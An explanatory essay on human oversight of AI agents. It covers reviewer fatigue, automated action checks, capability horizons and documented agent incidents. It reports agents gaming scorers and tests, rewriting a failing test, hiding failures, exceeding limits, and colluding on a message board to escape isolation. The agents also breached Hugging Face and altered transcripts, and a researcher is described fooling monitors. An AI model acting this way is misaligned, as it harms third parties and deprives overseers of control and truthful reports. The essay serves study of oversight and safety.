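Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at important moments. An agent could ask users to record their own view before it shows its recommendation, or ask what assumption their approval rests on. It could also group related actions so that a person reviews finished work instead of forty fragments. The researchers also want organisations that deploy agents to schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the underlying task without AI. These organisations would avoid appointing a reviewer who benefits when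 the work is approved, which is hard when the user is the reviewer.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and retraining or resting reviewers who miss them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Bainbridge thought artificially raising a machine's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the machine. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted might reduce that problem. The paper also acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

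Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying in advance what an agent may do without approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a version of this with 113 people, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading bank records to help with a trip budget. Rules that the participants wrote themselves blocked less of this overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which brought the decisions back to them during the day, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach. An organisation's security team might write better rules, but the result is a reason not to leave the job to each user.

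#### The objections

People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They also argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. A user who reads fewer requests after months of good results may have judged the agent correctly, and surveys that measure only how careful users are can't distinguish good judgement from complacency.

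The paper argues that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and can increase trust in a wrong answer, and no interface relieves a reviewer's fatigue. It also argues that people can't count on better-aligned models to make supervision unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such models and current laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Nor can training on human preferences be relied on to fix poor oversight if the people giving the feedback are worn down.

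### "The Oversight Fallacy"

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) makes a related argument based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Passi co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The fallacy is assuming that a workflow is supervised because a person is in it. Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor must know the system well enough, see enough of what it does, have meaningful control over it and be able to intervene in time. In the products they observed, developers mostly supplied means of intervention, such as approval prompts and pause buttons, but a pause button is of little use to a supervisor who can't tell when to press it.

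A laboratory testing agents on ordinary research tasks asked one to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent's answer fell within the accepted range and passed. When the researchers later reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Checking the output alone would not have caught the mistake, and the same method could have given a badly wrong answer for another set of flies.

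Supervisors could instead read the agent's full record, but these records are long. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A person would need about half an hour to read them. The laboratory's lead researcher had a better method for a different task, tracking the flies' legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the researcher could tell at a glance from a simple plot of the two whether the analysis had gone wrong at an early stage. But the plot could miss a subtle error, such as labels shifted by one video frame.

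Although these cases come from one laboratory and can't show how often such errors happen, they show that experts with time and a clear standard can find errors that an automatic score misses. Passi and Singh therefore recommend that developers let users trace each part of a result back to the steps behind it. They also recommend that deploying organisations secure access to logs before they adopt an agent, name who may halt it, and give that person time for the job. This takes considerable work, and a firm that bought agents to save staff time may be reluctant to do it.

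### Can another AI system do the routine checking?

The main reply to all this is that people shouldn't review routine actions. Another AI system can check them and send only the doubtful ones to a person. In the version Anthropic described in March, edits inside the project folder and harmless actions such as reading files skip the check. A fast filter examines everything else, and a slower model reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The check uses the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect the result. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

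A check of this kind greatly reduces how much a person has to review. Agent B took 2,000 actions a day, two of them harmful. At the 0.4% false-positive rate in Anthropic's sample, the check would flag about eight harmless actions a day, along with most of the harmful ones. A person can read ten requests properly, but not 2,000. In the experiment with planted commands, the check's catch rate also stayed the same however long the session lasted.

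Sending only doubtful cases to people works if the automated check can identify them. Anthropic tested its check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. It didn't mark these cases as doubtful, so nobody asked the user. Reducing interruptions also meant missing more overreaching actions. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of them, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, about twenty times as many as the full system.

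A second reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two checks that each miss 11% of dangerous actions would together miss about 1% if their errors were unrelated, but still 11% if they missed the same ones. Shared errors are a concern when one company's models power both the agent and the check, as they do in Claude Code. People can also miss the same actions as an automated check. In the experiment with planted commands, the automated check missed 116, and the human testers caught only six of those. Adding their review would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Attentive engineers working on their own systems might add much more.

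The reviewer also needs accurate information, because it can judge only what it sees. Agents altered records during the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of security in AI-assisted programming and found that most of the proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. Combining several such defences may therefore protect less than it appears to.

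Better agents would also bring back Bainbridge's problem. Suppose agent B improves until only one action in 100,000 is harmful. At 2,000 actions a day, it makes one harmful error every 50 days, while the check flags about 400 harmless actions. If a person reviews every flagged action, they could approve them all without reading them and be right more than 99% of the time. Planted errors could keep the reviewer alert, and a more accurate check would raise fewer false alarms. For the worst outcomes, a fixed limit on permissions is safer than either, because an agent with no access to the live database can't delete it even if the reviewer misses the error.

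## How can one tell when unsupervised operation has become hazardous?

A fixed limit on permissions works only if someone has decided which actions are too dangerous to leave to an agent. Leading AI companies set capability thresholds for whole models, but an employer usually has to judge a particular agent in its job. The employer needs to consider what harm the agent could do, how reliably it completes its work, and whether it follows its instructions when the work gets hard.

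### What could the action do, and would anyone notice in time?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting of researchers, AI developers and government safety institutes in Singapore in May 2026. Human oversight is the last of ten principles in its companion report on agents. According to the report, nobody can approve every step in a long chain of actions, so people should make decisions at points fixed in advance and match the supervision to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They can combine approval, live monitoring, batch review and checks by other AI systems. Autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default", so people can relax the approval requirements once an agent has shown that it is reliable.

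Severity is the amount of damage a wrong action could do, and reversibility is whether anyone can undo it. An action is sensitive if it touches private information or uses powers that people would not normally hand over, such as signing for a company. Reversibility depends on detectability, the chance that someone notices the harm in time, which the principle doesn't list. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, it can undo a deletion only if someone notices within that time.

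| | Editing a draft | Deleting a live database | Sending a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low until someone publishes or signs the text | Can stop the business | Up to the amount sent |
| Reversibility | Version history restores the text in seconds | Needs a backup that the agent couldn't also delete | Depends on the bank and the recipient, and gets harder by the hour |
| Sensitivity | Depends on the text | Often holds customers' personal data | Spends someone else's money |
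| Noticed in time? | Perhaps not, because a changed meaning looks like any other edit | Within minutes, because the service fails | Sometimes only when the accounts are checked at the end of the month |
| Sensible supervision | Review before publication | No permission to delete | No approval for small sums to known recipients, approval for the rest |

The draft is the least dangerous of the three, but it is also where mistakes are easiest to miss. If an agent changes 5 mg to 50 mg in a patient leaflet, the error has no effect until the leaflet goes to the printer, so a person should check the leaflet at that point instead of approving each edit.

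A rough calculation shows how much the stakes matter. Approval is worth its cost when

**c × p × L > k**

where p is the chance that the action contains a harmful error, c is the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, L is the loss if nobody catches one, and k is the cost of the review. Suppose a review takes $2 of somebody's time and catches 80% of errors. The last column uses the rule of three to show how many clean cases it would take to be 95% confident that errors are rare enough to skip approval.

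| Action | Loss from an uncaught error | Approval pays if errors are more common than | Clean cases needed to skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft | $10 | 1 in 4 | About 12 |
| Sending a payment | $5,000 | 1 in 2,000 | About 6,000 |
| Deleting a database | $500,000 | 1 in 200,000 | About 600,000 |

The Consensus's idea of earned autonomy works well for frequent, low-stakes actions but has little to offer for rare, ruinous ones. An agent can build a good enough record in an afternoon to be allowed to edit drafts alone, and a busy accounts department might record 6,000 error-free payments within a year or so. No company needs 600,000 database deletions, so no agent will ever build the record that would justify letting it delete databases alone.

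At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, having a reviewer approve each payment is worthwhile only if errors are more common than about one in 340. This weakens the case for approval, but the payments are still just as risky, which is a good reason to look for protection that doesn't depend on a reviewer. A shop can hold outgoing payments overnight or move deleted records to a folder that empties after a month. Google Cloud has proposed "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. Measures like these make an irreversible action reversible, which is often cheaper than monitoring it.

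Somebody also has to recognise a dangerous action before it happens. Singapore's governance framework for agents lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. A 300-line script with one line that deletes a table is much harder to classify than a button marked "Pay". Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one. If an agent reads a customer list and then emails it, someone who judges each action separately would let both through.

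### How reliable is the agent?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluator METR, measures what an agent can do by how long the same work takes a person. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

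The horizon, like METR's five-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, measures how long the work would take a human, not how long an agent can run alone.

#### From 50% to 99%

An employer who leaves an agent alone needs a success rate far above 50%, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. METR's curve has the form

**log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = β × (log h − log t)**

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. Those two points fix the curve. Extended to 99%, it gives a horizon of 29 seconds.

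In February 2026, METR first estimated the time horizons of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of 9 seconds, shorter than the weaker model's. This almost certainly doesn't mean that people can trust the stronger model only with shorter tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow much as the 50% and 80% horizons have, though the data can't settle the matter. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

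Even a reliable 99% figure would leave out what happens in the other 1%. The score is the same whether a failed agent stops and asks for help or overwrites a folder on its way to a wrong answer. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

An agent with a 50% success rate overall may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can find out which group a job belongs to by repeatedly testing the agent on that job. One successful trial isn't enough, because the job could still be in the mixed group.

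#### Where the measure stands now

In 2026, agents became too capable for METR's tasks to measure them well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too conservative.

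In January, METR (2026) had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on just 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The choice of statistical method also affected recent models' time horizons more than older models'. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, some recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' changed less. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

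Steps that look equal on the chart may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For an AI system, difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but climbs steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

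In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

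Models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Records from real work look very different from the chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on how the company's own researchers use agents. The agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers earlier OpenAI figures, reports that more than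 half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Extrapolating METR's measure to the best models of September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that this is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's internal data.

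The comparison probably overstates the gap. The 26.7-hour figure is projected from another index of capability, not measured by METR. Some tasks that researchers give their agents may be impossible for anyone, and a person who steps in halfway may just be in a hurry. But Naam is right about the direction of the gap, and an employer deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised should give more weight to records of similar work, preferably the employer's own, than to a chart of benchmark tasks.

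#### Getting it right every time

A related problem is that an agent may usually, but not always, get easy tasks right. If an agent reads the total correctly on 97% of invoices and its mistakes are random, it will get ten invoices in a row right only 74% of the time, and a hundred in a row about 5% of the time.

An agent that processes invoices all day repeats the same easy step, but the total may be in a different corner of the page or the date in another format, and each variation is another chance to fail. At 200 invoices a day, this agent would get about six wrong.

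The mistakes may also follow a pattern. If one supplier's layout causes them all, the agent will misread that supplier's invoices every time, and a trial on other suppliers' invoices won't reveal the problem. An employer should therefore test an agent many times on slightly different versions of an easy job before letting it do that job unsupervised.

### Does the agent keep to its instructions?

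Reliability tests treat failures as mistakes, but agents have also acted against what their users clearly wanted, and sometimes hidden it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, looked at this problem inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether the companies' own agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

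Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored agents. METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions an agent can take), motive (whether it might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt would get past the company's safeguards).

**Means.** METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that, when progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives an example of poor judgement on an open-ended task. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in four attempts.

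**Motive.** METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme steps to gain long-term power. But it found that when tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived users or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. One agent assigned to speed up a program interfered with the timer instead. On one especially hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. 80,000 Hours suggests that the drive to complete a task could be enough to motivate a rogue deployment, because an agent that runs out of computing power has a better chance of finishing if it takes more.

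Training that rewards the appearance of success is enough to produce this kind of motive, without any hatred of people or wish for freedom. The motive also makes an agent's behaviour on easy work a poor guide to its behaviour on hard work. Companies report much lower rates of cheating than METR does, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to the difficulty of METR's tasks.

**Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many real instances of bad behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. The most capable models still need to reason in written language to do hard tasks, so a company that reads their reasoning has a good chance of seeing such a plan.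 The researcher thought that a model taking many hostile actions would be caught within days, or at most weeks.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a determined effort to shut it down.

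#### The 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid discovery. The scale runs from staying within the task to resisting an active investigation, so each score indicates how much supervision it would have taken to catch or stop the agent.

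Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if somebody had applied it. That condition matters for unsupervised agents because an incident that is minor in a company where a monitor reads every log is serious in one that keeps logs but never opens them.

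The collection can't show how common such behaviour is. METR picked 18 of the cases from its own evaluations because they were interesting, out of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that wanted to stay anonymous. Anthropic's large share may be due as much to its willingness to publish as to its models' conduct. A Claude model also graded how serious each case was within its tier. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

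#### What METR could not promise

METR says openly that the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability. A company could leave unannounced until it had approved the private information about itself. All four named companies stayed, but a reader can't tell whether another company began and withdrew.

Companies could also remove or anonymise private information. METR noted a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It did all this partly because it depends on good relations with the companies it assesses.

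The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR stands by the report's conclusions. The main finding is probably sound, since it is unflattering to all four companies. The reassuring half deserves more caution, because it depends partly on what the companies knew and chose to share.

It is also becoming out of date. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026, but the first still seems to be the only one it has published. Its November study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic was separate, and Anthropic had METR redact much of the evidence.

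### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers think no test could justify removing human control entirely. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the system writes and runs new code without limits that people have set in advance. The paper examines values such as safety, privacy, security and accuracy, and finds that the risks to people increase with each level.

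They worry most about safety, because a system that can harm people's lives puts everything else at risk too. They also see no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, since an agent that leaves people some control could provide most of the same help. They cite a false alarm in 1980 as a warning: American computers wrongly reported a Soviet missile attack, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

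The case against letting an agent operate unsupervised is stronger than it may first seem, because a clean record is weak evidence that rare harms won't occur. If one failure could be catastrophic, no practical number of clean cases would be enough to justify removing supervision.

Critics can object that the definition is either too broad or too narrow. Millions of people now use coding agents that write and run their own code, and most would not describe these tools as beyond human control. Applying the definition to all of them would condemn a great deal of useful and fairly safe work. But hardly anyone is building a system with no limits, since even a highly autonomous agent runs on somebody's account with somebody's permissions, so a definition restricted to such systems would cover almost nothing.

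Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from the reach of its tools, which suggests another reply. An unsupervised agent working offline on a copy of some data may be safer than a closely supervised one with access to a bank account. On this view, people should restrict what agents can access and worry less about how often a person approves their actions. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that such restrictions are a form of human control, and that their objection is to agents that can escape them.

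The hardest objection to answer is that people may supervise agents poorly. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw, and the automated check did far better. Mitchell and Ghosh have since argued that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. If so, insisting on a human supervisor may provide less safety than their earlier paper assumed. They could reasonably conclude that agents should have less autonomy, rather than more autonomy with tired people watching, but a company could equally conclude that it should rely on better automated checks.

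Much of the disagreement disappears if one distinguishes approving an agent's actions from being able to stop it. The case for having a person approve every action is weak, for the reasons already given, but there is a much stronger case for never building an agent whose owners can't stop it or withdraw its permissions. Few of the replies address this second case.

### When the tests disagree

Suppose the coding agent that repaired the shop's checkout has made 3,000 repairs, and nobody has reported harm. By the rule of three, the shop can be fairly confident that the agent causes harm in fewer than one repair in 1,000, provided someone would have noticed any harm.

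Under the action test, letting this agent release a repair without approval seems reasonable if staff can restore the old version in a minute and refund anyone who was overcharged. Letting it reorganise the customer database without approval does not seem reasonable, because one bad change could permanently destroy data. The agent's excellent record is good evidence about repairs, but it has never reorganised a database.

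A more reliable agent can also behave worse. If one agent fails at 30% of its jobs and always reports the failure, and another fails at 1% and hides it, then over 1,000 jobs the first sends 300 back to the engineers, which is expensive and annoying, while the second lets ten hidden faults through to customers. The second would look far better on METR's chart, unless METR's checks for cheating caught it, but the first is safer to leave unsupervised.

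A model can also fail the conduct test in one job and be harmless in another. The agents METR studied worked inside AI companies, often with many of the permissions of the staff who used them. The same model in a tool that can only suggest one of five acne creams might be just as ready to cheat, but it could not take over any computers. Its operators would still need to check that it was choosing the right cream.

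The Singapore Consensus's companion report covers agents that malfunction or are hijacked or misused. It leaves out agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goals. Its approach to earned autonomy therefore depends on an honest record, an assumption that METR's findings call into question.

Suppose an engineer at the shop now discovers that the agent rewrote a failing test to make it pass during one difficult repair. The action test still gives the same result, since staff can restore the old version. But the record of 3,000 clean repairs is now much less informative, because nobody knows how many others passed the same way. Before relying on that record again, the shop would have to run the original tests on the repaired code, using a copy the agent can't edit.

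## What happened in 2026 when agents ran with little supervision?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got into systems the company had meant to keep off-limits. Hundreds of them broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face, and some altered the records of their own work. Nobody had told them to do either. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the break-in until nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

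### How the agents left their limits

According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files stored online. OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software, and left a file there in the process. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note on the service asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the note and added their own. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they were now using the service as a message board, and by 26 May they had found a way onto the internet.

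In late June, agents took administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The main test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions allowed no other method, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

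Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and started a new board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online, ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

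The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by just handing in the flags.

Some agents also practised deceiving the scorer. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of them, so that they showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

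Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm outside systems. It paused until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then carried on as though someone had authorised it. The agents had in effect set up an approval step that involved no person. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the investigators' search found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a person, but none did.

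### Who noticed, and what they did

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

| Date | Who noticed | What they saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent using the message board and reaching the internet | Leaders of the July response still didn't know about the board |
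| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff, after an automatic alert | Agents probing the internal network and using the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff, after the crash | An unauthorised administrator account | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing two days later |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | An intruder in its servers | It shut the intruder out, and told the public on 16 July |
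| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff, after an automatic alert | Unusual activity involving internal credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and, a day later, made the link to Hugging Face |

The entry for 27 June is the most damaging to OpenAI. Two weeks before the attack, its staff knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating through a shared service and using it to reach other parts of the network. The technical report records what the staff advised but not why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report includes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. OpenAI's shorter public account does quote the models. The omission of the employees' reasoning is more serious, because a regulator or court would want to know why they thought it was safe to continue.

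Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in itself. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know which model was behind it. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used a freely downloadable model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

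On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, after finding some Hugging Face credentials while investigating its own agents, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had used them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

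OpenAI then came under pressure to explain itself. In ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue asks the company to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report, which the company published on 26 August. Platformer notes that no rule required OpenAI to publish so much.

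### Which supervision was missing

The agents could act without anyone's approval. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. The tests also lacked the standing instructions and automated review of risky actions that customers' agents get. OpenAI relied instead on isolation, which the agents got past by using previously unknown flaws.

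OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but says it "did not run" on these tests. The company says the version in place by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had by then tuned its monitoring with hindsight, so the result does not show that the July version would have done as well.

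An earlier alarm might not have been enough. The June alert came two weeks before the attack, and staff let the test continue. When OpenAI did act, on 19 July, staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing would have been the right default on 27 June. The rule still depends on somebody responding, and OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody does.

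### How independent was the investigation?

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well the company had investigated, or whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions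 they noted.

Critics doubt that this is enough. Jackson and Ford (2026) call the limits of the investigation "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. The largest gap covers the days after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. According to Platformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that public evidence can't rule out that agents left copies of themselves running inside the company, though he doubts they did. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew of and rebuilt the affected systems, but no outside investigator has published a check of this.

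The investigators acknowledged two further weaknesses. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's work but were not confident that they would have caught any.

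In the investigators' defence, they read raw material that OpenAI did not have to share, corrected the common belief that the agents were after the answers, and published findings unflattering to OpenAI. Their account of the agents is probably sound, and it is fair to call the investigation independent on that subject. Its terms excluded OpenAI's own conduct, so it was not an independent inquiry into the company, and the investigators were not, in Bovens's terms, a forum that could judge it.

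### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's other cases

The attack on Hugging Face was not the only incident. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

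Both reactions are reasonable, because a breach can do little damage and still leave a government unable to check for damage, warn anyone or close the hole for about three months. The dates don't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened. If the company didn't know, it needed better monitoring, but if it knew and kept quiet, the problem was the lack of an effective duty to report. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already found the intrusion itself.

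By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Like METR's earlier collection of 44 incidents, the list can't show how often agents misbehave. But much of this behaviour happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so the public was learning about warning signs months after they occurred.

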